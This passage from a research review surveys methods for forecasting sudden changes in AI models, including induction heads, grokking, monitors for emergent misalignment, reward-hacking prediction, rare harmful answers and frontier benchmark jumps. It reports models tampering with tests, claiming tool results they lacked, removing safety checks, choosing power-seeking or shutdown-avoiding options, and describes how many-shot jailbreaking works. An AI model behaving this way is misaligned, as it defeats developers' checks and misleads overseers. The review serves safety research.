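Statistics of the training text mainly affected whether induction heads formed, and how strongly, rather than when. Models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer never formed them, probably because more than 95 per cent of such short passages contain no repeated pair of tokens. To find the boundary, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text and varied two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage. Reliability is how often such a token is followed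 by the same token as before. The boundary was roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Reliability has to be about 20 per cent if half the tokens are repeats, and about 37 per cent if only a tenth are. A developer could check both figures before training a model.

### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

The formula gives the same forecast for every run with the same settings, so it can't predict which seeds will change early or late. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether signals measured during training could. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, using identical settings but different seeds. Each token in the language depended on the one before it, and some passages repeated at varying distances so that a model couldn't predict the repeats just by learning to look at a fixed position.

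Howe counted induction as present once repeating a random sequence lowered the model's loss by at least 2 units at two evaluations in a row. A drop of 2 units means the model gives the right token about 7.4 times as much probability. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

The internal warning came when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. The second warning came when the training loss fell below 2.077. Howe chose this threshold after seeing the results, to make the loss as effective a warning as possible. A third signal was the slight improvement in copying that precedes the main jump.

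| Signal | Rank correlation with the time induction appeared | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Formula from training settings | None, since every run gets the same forecast | Available before training |
| Training loss below 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Previous-token head above 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Early improvement in copying | −0.03 | Not reported |

The loss and the previous-token head both ranked the runs in almost exactly the right order. But the loss crossed its threshold only when the jump was under way, and in at least one run crossed it 25 steps too late. The previous-token head gave 825 to 1,125 steps of warning, about 15 per cent of the time induction took to appear.

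This lead time varied so little that Howe could use the warning to forecast when the event would happen. Howe used 15 of the runs to measure how far the lead time typically strayed from 975 steps, and set an interval that should contain the event 90 per cent of the time. The interval was about 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 of the other runs.

Without watching the next run at all, someone who had seen these 30 results could predict that it would develop induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a range of 1,750 steps. Watching the internal signal, the previous-token head, narrows that range to about 300 steps. This gain is real but modest in absolute terms, because the seeds didn't differ much. Howe had required in advance that the slowest run take at least 1.3 times as long as the fastest, and the actual ratio was 1.31.

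### Runs in which induction cannot form

All 30 runs eventually developed induction, so they can't be used to measure how often the warning would be false. Howe therefore trained 15 more models that could not develop induction. Ten were trained on the same language without any repeated passages, so an induction head would have been no use. The other five had only one layer, too few to form induction heads.

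None of the 15 runs produced a false alarm. This surprised Howe, who had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition. It didn't form, because a model can learn which token usually follows the current one without looking back at the previous token. The ten runs without repetition were therefore an easy test, since they lacked both the precursor and the ability.

Howe then designed a harder language in which the next token also depended on the previous one, so a previous-token head would help a model whether or not it ever developed induction. In ten runs without repetition, the head reached the warning threshold every time, between steps 650 and 4,400, giving ten false warnings.

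The previous-token head is useful for several tasks, so its presence doesn't show which of them the model is about to learn. Howe therefore counted a warning only when, at the same evaluation, the head was above its threshold and the model showed the slight early improvement in copying. Howe fixed this rule before these runs began. The combined signal gave no false alarms on the blocked runs in either language. On ten runs of the harder language in which induction did appear, it ranked the runs in the exact order in which induction appeared, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps.

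This success is harder to credit to the internal component, because a warning that needs two signals comes only when the later one appears. If the previous-token head formed as early in these ten runs as it did in the blocked ones, the improvement in copying would have determined when the warning came, even though that improvement had carried no information about timing in the first language. Howe doesn't report how well each signal alone would have ranked these runs, so the relative contributions of the circuit and the behaviour are unclear.

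The combined signal produced no false alarms on 33 blocked runs across all its experiments. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate were 9 per cent, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms in 33 runs.

### Forecasts for new settings

Howe next fixed the original rule, which used only the previous-token head, and applied it once to new runs with different settings.

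| What changed | Runs in which the event fell inside the forecast interval | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A wider model and fewer repeated passages | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps |
| A different artificial language of the same kind | 9 of 10 | 988 steps |

These are the kind of prospective tests that Barez and colleagues ask for, but they are very small. Each test also included three blocked runs, and none gave a false alarm.

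The fixed gap of 975 steps failed when Howe changed the speed of learning. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The earlier tests had succeeded partly because they left the overall pace of training much the same. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the warning typically came 84 per cent of the way to the event, which gives a different rule:

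time of event ≈ 1.19 × time of warning

Howe then fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the warning time and tested it at another learning rate. All five events fell inside it, between 1.16 and 1.23 times the warning time.

This rule applies more widely but is less precise. After a warning at step 5,000, the central forecast is step 5,950 and the interval runs from 5,550 to 6,800. This 1,250-step interval is more than four times as wide as the original and not much narrower than the whole spread between seeds in the first experiment. The rule would be most useful for a new training setup, where a developer has no earlier runs to show roughly when induction will appear. Howe has no tested explanation for the 84 per cent figure, which may differ for other abilities or architectures.

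### Failures on grokking

Before turning to induction, Howe developed the scoring method on 466 grokking runs and found that a warning can easily look better than it is. Some runs used modular arithmetic and others used images of handwritten digits. Many included interventions that changed the time of generalisation by a factor of up to about 100.

On the image task, a forecast that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60 per cent of the delay before generalisation. It gave no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure, and did well on new runs with predictions registered in advance. However, these forecasts failed when Howe fitted them to ordinary runs and applied them to runs with interventions. The median lead time of a warning based on the weight norm fell to zero, because the interventions held the norm at values where ordinary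 networks never generalise. The combined forecast used the norm to rule out false alarms, so it failed for the same reason.

A simpler measure of the network's internal representation still gave useful early warning under the interventions, but was prone to false alarms on other data. Howe got the best compromise by accepting its warnings only when the weight norm was in a range that earlier experiments had shown to allow generalisation. This gave a lead time of 12,400 steps, about 53 per cent of the delay.

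No method kept false alarms below 5 per cent on modular arithmetic. Some arithmetic networks had built the complete internal structure but were prevented from generalising, and they showed stronger signs of progress than networks that were about to generalise. Thresholds fitted to either arithmetic or images didn't work on the other.

The most impressive early result was an apparent warning 34,200 steps ahead, from a general statistic of the weights that required no knowledge of the task. When Howe repeated the test on new runs, the statistic gave false alarms. It had mostly been detecting which runs had received an intervention.

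Howe drew several rules for testing warnings from these failures. Researchers should define the event by a fixed level of performance. Howe first used half of each run's maximum, but nobody knows that maximum until the run ends, and one unusual measurement can distort it. They should report lead time together with accuracy, because a signal that detects the event only as it happens can still rank runs perfectly. They also need enough runs without the event, including some that develop the precursor for another reason. Howe requires at least five in each part of the data, which is very few. A signal with a false-alarm rate of 45 per cent would still produce no false alarms in five such runs about one time in twenty.

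Howe also separates runs that ended too soon for the ability to appear from runs in which it was impossible. Developers would have to weigh missed warnings against false alarms. Barez and colleagues cite an argument that missed warnings are worse when predicting whether a model will memorise a particular passage, because the developer ends up with a full-sized model that can leak the passage, whereas a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run.

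### Strength of the evidence

Howe's comparison is the most direct evidence that an internal component can give earlier warning than the loss, but it is a single-author preprint based on very small models trained on one graphics card. It covers only one ability, which suits the method unusually well because researchers already knew which component to watch and had good reason to expect it to appear before the ability. For most abilities that worry developers, nobody has identified a precursor.

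Howe registered a plan to compare the two signals by rank correlation, and on that measure the internal signal tied with the loss. The internal signal won on lead time, which Howe emphasized only after the results were in. Howe reports the tie openly and argues, reasonably, that rank correlation was a poor choice of measure. The registrations are dated entries in Howe's own public code repository, so the order of events is on record, but no independent party vouches for it.

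A fixed threshold on average loss is also a simple baseline. A trained forecaster such as NeuNeu, described in the previous section, might give more warning.

Howe also examined public models. In Pythia, the previous-token head had formed by 1.07 billion tokens, when induction was still absent. Induction heads and copying had both appeared by the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion. The order was the same in two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. On four of the five sets of Pythia checkpoints, the previous-token head gave an earlier warning than the best loss threshold.

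The OLMo results suggest that the formula based on training settings may not hold for every model family. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out because its first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, by which time they expected induction heads to have formed. Yet Howe found that the first-generation OLMo model still fell short of the threshold for copying after 8 billion. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the heads' attention began to change, whereas Howe waited for a large improvement in predictions, but a gap of several billion tokens between the two would be surprisingly long.

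Public checkpoints can't test forecasts for individual seeds, because there is usually only one run at each setting.

### How much ordinary training runs differ

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, addressed part of this problem by training 45 more Pythia models. Together with the originals, this gave ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly consistent. Performance began to improve after about 1,000 steps at every size, and internal representations of grammar and meaning developed along similar paths.

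Despite their similar average scores, models that differed only in their seed agreed only moderately on individual answers in two multiple-choice tests. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A forecast may therefore reliably predict a model's average ability but not its answer to a particular question.

Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters had sudden rises in loss and poor final scores. Van der Wal and colleagues analysed them with the hidden Markov model described earlier. Both runs entered one of the model's states too early and missed the next, long before their test scores fell. An internal change again came first, but in whole-model statistics rather than in a named component.

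The time each run spent in the different states accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in final scores at this size. With only ten runs, two of them extreme, that figure mostly reflects the method's ability to separate the two failures from the rest. The early departure was visible in hindsight, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final scores from an unfinished run.

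Pythia's early checkpoints are also too far apart to repeat Howe's experiment. If Pythia's seeds varied by 30 per cent, as Howe's did, most of the difference in when induction heads form would fall between two checkpoints. Researchers could fill the gap by retraining the smaller Pythia models for a few thousand steps and saving checkpoints more often, which would take a small fraction of the full runs' compute.

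### A comparison in fine-tuning

The lead-time advantage did not appear in a larger comparison on a different kind of change. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow material, such as bad financial advice. They looked for seven directions in a model's activations corresponding to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Every ten steps, they measured how far the model had moved along each direction and used this to predict whether more than 6 per cent of its answers would be misaligned.

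The monitor was fitted to fine-tuning runs on four datasets, then tested on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets. The runs used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| What the monitor measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
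| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The total change in activations, an aggregate internal measure, did better than the loss, and the seven directions did better still. In this case, it helped both to look inside the model and to measure separate directions there. The choice of directions also mattered, since seven random ones missed 43.9 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints. But none of these measures identifies a circuit, and Nghiem and colleagues note that their monitor doesn't show what causes the misalignment.

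The monitor gave almost no advance notice. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, so the median lead time was zero. All five of its false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, rather than in runs that stayed below the threshold. The monitor takes few resources to run, so it is useful for deciding when to run a full behavioural test.

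## Can sudden changes in fine-tuning and in use be anticipated?

A model's behaviour can change sharply after pre-training. Fine-tuning on a few thousand bad examples can make a helpful model malicious, reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, and a long enough prompt can reverse a model's answers without changing its weights. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, described in the previous section, detected harmful fine-tuning but gave almost no advance warning. Researchers have forecast cheating and rare harmful answers further ahead, using only the models' outputs. In fine-tuning, an internal feature has given an earlier sign than a behavioural test, but it is less clear what that sign predicts.

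### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that other kinds of bad training data also cause it.

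Models were tested with 44 questions, and an answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Incorrect advice about health, law and personal finance had similar effects, while correct advice did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also made another OpenAI model, o3-mini, broadly misaligned.

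Turner and colleagues looked for the simplest setting that would produce the effect. They found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, according to Wang and colleagues, and a model with 14 billion could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while staying coherent 99 per cent of the time. Training a rank-1 adapter was enough to produce the effect. Such an adapter is a small addition to one weight matrix that can change the matrix's output along only a single direction, so researchers have very little to search through when they look for what changed.

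Models trained with rank-1 adapters learn the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, according to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper that reviews this work. The transition appears in both the adapter's parameters and measurements of misalignment. This is good evidence of a sudden internal change, but it doesn't show that the direction forms early enough to serve as a warning.

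Arnold and Lörch (2025) also found that behaviour changes well after a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training examples push on the weights at a given step. The gradient norm is an aggregate internal measure, so a developer could use this warning without finding the misalignment direction. Arnold and Lörch propose that the length of the delay follows a law that Truong and colleagues derived for delayed changes in a network's representations, but they leave the proof for this kind of fine-tuning open. To use the signal, a developer would also need to know how often the gradient norm peaks during harmless fine-tuning.

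### A feature that rose before the test score

Wang and colleagues looked for the internal cause of emergent misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of a very large set. Theirs had 2.1 million features, which they learned from GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text. They then narrowed these down in three steps:

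1. They measured how much each feature's average activation on the test questions rose after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features that rose most.
2. They added each of these features to the original GPT-4o's activations to see whether it made the model misaligned.
3. They subtracted the strongest ones from misaligned models to see whether the misalignment went away.

Ten features passed. The strongest, which the researchers called the toxic persona feature, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters in pre-training, and that training on bad advice strengthens the imitation, including the characters' other habits, because such a character would give bad advice.

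The evidence of early warning comes from models fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad data. With health advice, misalignment appeared in the test when 25 per cent of the answers were incorrect. With code, 75 per cent of the answers had to be insecure before the model became even mildly misaligned. In both cases, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5 per cent bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

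The experiment varied the share of bad data and trained a separate model on each mixture, so it does not show how many training steps in advance an alarm could warn of misalignment. The models trained on 5 per cent bad data never became misaligned by the researchers' test, so an alarm on one of them would strictly be a false alarm. It would still be useful if the developer planned to add more data from the same source, or if the test had missed something.

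There is some evidence that the test misses some bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues also studied models that had learned reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A version of o3-mini learned to tamper with the tests that checked its programs, and by the end of training it did this about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of similar cheating. Both models scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions, yet both became more likely to claim results from tools they didn't have and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a goal. These behaviours increased during o3-mini's training but decreased in a version with a stricter grader. The toxic persona feature was more active in the GPT-4o model that cheated than in one trained on honest solutions.

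The reward-hacking result is the better test of the feature, because Wang and colleagues chose it using models that gave bad advice and then applied it to a different kind of misbehaviour. That choice was retrospective because it required misaligned models to compare. They partly removed this requirement by ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the misalignment questions. The toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm still ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million, so someone reading through the list might have noticed them without knowing what to expect.

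However, the baseline in this comparison is weak. The misalignment score counts only answers that a grader rates above a threshold, so it could stay at zero when the probability of malicious answers rises slightly. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the feature with a continuous behavioural measure, which might have risen just as early.

Developers can also forecast changes before any fine-tuning. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, use a written description of a trait, such as malice or flattery, to find a direction in a model's activations that they call a persona vector. Movement along this vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with the change in the model's personality. Developers can measure how far training examples point along the vector, then remove data that would instil the trait before training starts.

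Any monitor of this kind assumes that a direction keeps its meaning while the model changes. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) provides some evidence for this in the case of reward hacking. It compares the directions for three concepts in a model before reinforcement learning with those in two trained versions, one of which had the opportunity to cheat. The cosine similarity was at least 0.99 in every case (1 means identical directions). A monitor can therefore use directions from the original model to track the trained one, but this result doesn't show that its readings would change before the cheating starts.

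### Predicting reward hacking from training diagnostics

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tried to predict reward hacking from summary measurements. The study used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well with it. Abahana compared each model's answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints, and counted a change as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while a separate AI judge's score fell.

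This happened in 14 per cent of comparisons under the most aggressive training settings. It was often confined to particular prompts. In 3 of 12 settings, reward hacking occurred on individual prompts but did not show up in the average scores.

To predict reward hacking, Abahana used only measurements from the earlier checkpoint, including both scores, the reward model's uncertainty, how far the model had drifted from its starting point, and the length and variety of its answers. The forecast had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, meaning there was an 82% chance that it assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of reward hacking than to a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

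The forecast's ROC-AUC of 0.82 makes its warnings sound more useful than they would be in practice, because only 6.6 per cent of the test cases were reward hacking. The forecast caught 79 per cent of those cases, but only one in six of its warnings was correct. In a test set of about 576 cases, it would have caught about 30 of the 38 cases of reward hacking and raised about 150 false alarms.

Some of the forecast's success may also have little to do with reward hacking. The judge scored answers from 1 to 10, so an answer already at 10 could not improve and one at 1 could not get worse. An unusually low reward score is also more likely to rise next time by chance. A forecast based only on the two previous scores would be a fairer baseline than guessing. Abahana also split the cases at random, so the same prompts and training runs supplied data for both fitting and testing the forecast. The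 models were about the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and Abahana presents the result as evidence about these runs only.

The research group EleutherAI has tried to detect exploits while they are still very rare. To estimate how likely an exploit is, its researchers start the model's reasoning with text that makes the exploit more likely, then correct for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, but their trend perfectly separated the types of exploit that later emerged from those that did not. The group cautions that this prediction task may be unrealistic and that the method still needs testing in real reinforcement learning.

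### Simulating a training run

The most thorough forecast of reward hacking, in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), doesn't use a model's internals. *SimHack* tries to predict the onset of reward hacking before a training run starts. It defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit a loophole. The models were learning to solve programming problems in environments with one of two known loopholes.

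How often a model cheated before training was a poor guide to when cheating would set in, because the onset also depends on how quickly the odds of cheating grow during training. Suppose one model starts by cheating on 1 per cent of attempts, and each training step raises its odds of cheating by 10 per cent. It will reach 50 per cent after about 48 steps. A second model starts at 2 per cent, but its odds rise by only 5 per cent per step, so it takes about 80 steps. The growth rate depends on the training settings, such as the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each one.

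SimHack estimates these growth rates from a few completed runs. For every problem, it keeps track of the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, cheating or something else. It then repeats two operations:

1. It draws a random set of attempts at the problems scheduled for that step, using the current probabilities.
2. It updates the probabilities for all the problems, according to what happened in those attempts.

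The update has the form

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

where α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and β introduces new ones. Both depend on the attempts just drawn, so successful cheating on one problem can make cheating more likely on others. (In practice, SimHack applies the update to the logits and then converts them to probabilities.) Because the attempts are random, repeated simulations give a range of onset times.

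Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new combinations of settings. They had trained the larger model ten times with each combination. As a baseline, they used five of those runs to predict the other five.

| Source of the forecast | Error in the median onset | Rank correlation across settings |
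|---|---|---|
| Five real runs with the same settings | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |

The simulation gave better forecasts than real runs did, partly because of how the runs were divided. If the five runs used for the forecast happen to reach the onset late, the five left over will tend to reach it early, which roughly doubles the apparent error. Even so, SimHack's error is probably close to the lowest that this test allows. Its advantage almost disappeared when the researchers compared cautious estimates, meaning the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached the onset.

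The runs had already been done, but the researchers withheld these outcomes from the simulator. They then used SimHack to search for an order of problems that would delay cheating. In new training runs, the orders it selected delayed the onset of cheating by 96.6 per cent. The simulations also suggested that going from easy problems to hard ones makes cheating worse.

SimHack needs a detector that recognises the cheating, completed runs in which the cheating happened, and new runs that draw on the same pool of problems. It can therefore predict when a known exploit will spread in a larger model. But a larger model might also find an exploit that the smaller one never used, and the smaller model's runs would contain no data for predicting how quickly that exploit would spread.

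### Rare answers in large numbers of conversations

A model can also appear to change when only the number of people using it has changed. If one prompt in 50,000 produces dangerous instructions, a developer who tests 1,000 prompts will probably see no failures, and the behaviour will seem to emerge after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from a test in which none occurred.

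A prompt that usually produces a refusal may still produce a harmful answer once in a thousand or a million attempts. This chance is called the prompt's elicitation probability. For some behaviours, researchers can calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to each token, without waiting for a failure.

Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. A result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, suggests that for large n

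Q(n) = exp(−c × n^(−k))

where c and k are positive constants. This is the curve that Hu and colleagues used for tiny success rates, with the number of prompts in place of the number of parameters. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001 per cent and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01 per cent. The formula then gives the following forecast.

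| Number of prompts, n | Level that one prompt in n exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, with prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for sets up to about 1,000 times larger. Their baseline was a log-normal curve fitted to all the prompts in the test, not just the most dangerous ones. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

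| What they forecast | Error from the highest ten | Error from the log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a dangerous level | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, which is large, but 72 per cent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. The log-normal curve also underestimated the highest probability, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake, 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

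Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model given one of 100,000 different sets of background instructions would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Their average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal curve. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the smaller test made the model prefer the bad option. In those cases, the errors were closer, at 14 and 18 points respectively.

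The forecasts covered prompts that had not been used to make them, but the researchers generated the small and large sets in the same way. Real users may write very different prompts, and people who want harmful answers will adapt when an approach fails. The researchers didn't test either case.

The method could help settle the question about the toxic persona feature. Measuring elicitation probabilities in the models trained on 5 per cent bad data would show whether malicious answers had already become more likely, even though none appeared in the test. If they had, a behavioural measure could have given the same warning without a sparse autoencoder.

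### When a prompt reverses a model's behaviour

A model's behaviour can change as a user adds examples to a prompt. In many-shot jailbreaking, a long prompt is filled with examples of behaviour that the developer trained the model to avoid. At first the model still avoids it, but as the examples accumulate, the model starts to follow them. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, developed an equation for when this happens.

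The researchers mainly used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and asked it whether it agreed with various statements. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, each answered as a particular persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, would answer it. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations in one layer. This vector was the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of examples.

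They treat the model as having a degree of belief that it should answer in the persona, and propose that examples and steering both change that belief. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a·m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b represents the model's initial belief, a is the effect of steering, and γ and α describe how the evidence from examples builds up. With α between 0 and 1, each new example adds less than the one before. The answer flips when p passes 50 per cent, which happens at

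N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the probability of answering in the persona is 0.2 per cent with no examples, 12 per cent with 16, 50 per cent with 36 and 88 per cent with 64. Steering with m = 1 lowers the number of examples needed to reach 50 per cent from 36 to 16, and steering with m = −1 raises it to 64. With 36 examples, changing m from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 12 to 88 per cent.

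Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to the model's average behaviour at some steering strengths and predicted its behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for flip points. These are close fits for such a simple equation, but they don't show that it predicts better than other equations would. Many other S-shaped curves would also correlate strongly with probabilities that follow an S-shaped curve from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

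The test also held out steering strengths rather than long prompts, so the researchers already knew how the model responded to many examples at similar strengths. A developer worried about many-shot jailbreaking would want to fit the equation to short prompts, where the model still refuses, and predict how many examples would make it comply. This is possible in principle, because the log odds rise steadily well before the answer changes, but the cross-validation didn't test it.

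The equation doesn't identify the parts of the model that add up the evidence. Steering worked in only one layer or a few, which suggests where researchers might look for these parts. Steering had no clear effect on some other models, and at high strengths its effects no longer matched the equation.

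## Were the recent jumps of the most capable systems foreseen?

Most of the forecasts described so far were for small models, or for changes that researchers had produced on purpose. The record for the most capable systems is mixed. Extending a straight line through their overall scores could have predicted the general level of the newest models quite well, but not which tests they would suddenly master. OpenAI has also used tests of what a model could do to warn that the model might be about to cross a danger threshold.

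### A general index that rises steadily

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks, with at least four scores for each model. Epoch introduced it in October 2025 because the best models kept reaching the top of individual tests, so those tests no longer showed which model was better. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using models that took several of the same tests. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

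In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

Epoch also extends the line into the future. Using data from 1 September 2026, it projected a score of 165.3 for a record-setting model released on 3 September, with a 90 per cent interval from 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists its score as 167. This fell within the forecast interval, but the test was easy because the existing record, 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was already inside the interval, so a model that barely beat it would also have counted as a success.

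A longer-range forecast would have worked too. A straight line fitted to only the six record-setting models from September 2024 to August 2025 reaches 165.4 on Astra's release date, almost 13 months after the last of them. However, that calculation uses the 2026 version of the index. Epoch recalculates all scores as it adds models and benchmarks, so nobody had exactly these numbers in August 2025.

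A forecaster who started earlier and extended the trend for models without reasoning training to June 2026 would have predicted about 144, 19 points below the actual record. Extending a straight line can't predict when a new training method will make the trend steeper. Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 in an analysis that includes a model from November 2025, so it identified the change more than a year after it began.

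The same analysis found a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024 on a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Forecasts of this measure are now hard to check for the best models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If one forecaster predicted 32 hours for the next model and another predicted 64, METR couldn't say who was right.

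### Why scores on single tests jump

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. An AI agent has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

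A steady rise in general ability can produce a jump like this. Take the S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues used, with a model's index value C in place of their combined benchmark scores:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (C − d)))

where d is the test's difficulty and k is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A curve through the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which held the record in March, and GPT-6 Astra has k = 0.48 and d = 165.9. On this curve, going from 155 to 156 on the index adds 0.3 percentage points to the ARC-AGI-3 score, and going from 165 to 166 adds about 12.

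Two other models give a rough check on the curve.

| Model | Epoch's index | Score on the curve | Actual ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0.5% (used to fit the curve) | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 9% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 11% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 63% (used to fit the curve) | 62.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to what the curve predicts, but Claude Opus 5 scored almost three times its predicted score, according to the figure in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The two models have nearly the same score on the index, so general ability can't explain why Opus 5 did four times as well as Sol on these games.

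This would have made Astra's score very hard to forecast in August. A forecaster who had the right kind of curve and used Epoch's projection of 165.3 for the next record would have predicted 38 per cent from a curve through Opus 4.6 and Sol, but 84 per cent from one through Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. Either forecast would have been a useful warning of a big jump, but this calculation is made in hindsight, when knowing the result helps in choosing the curve.

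FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, shows a similar rise over a longer period. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Epoch corrected the problem set between those dates after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if errors were as common in Tier 4 as elsewhere, and every error had made graders reject correct answers, the July 2025 score would have been only about 9 per cent on the sound problems.

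Test designers also contribute to these jumps. They usually want a new benchmark to be too hard for existing models, so scores start on the flat part of the curve. A few releases later, the best models may score close to 100 per cent, and the benchmark can't measure further progress.

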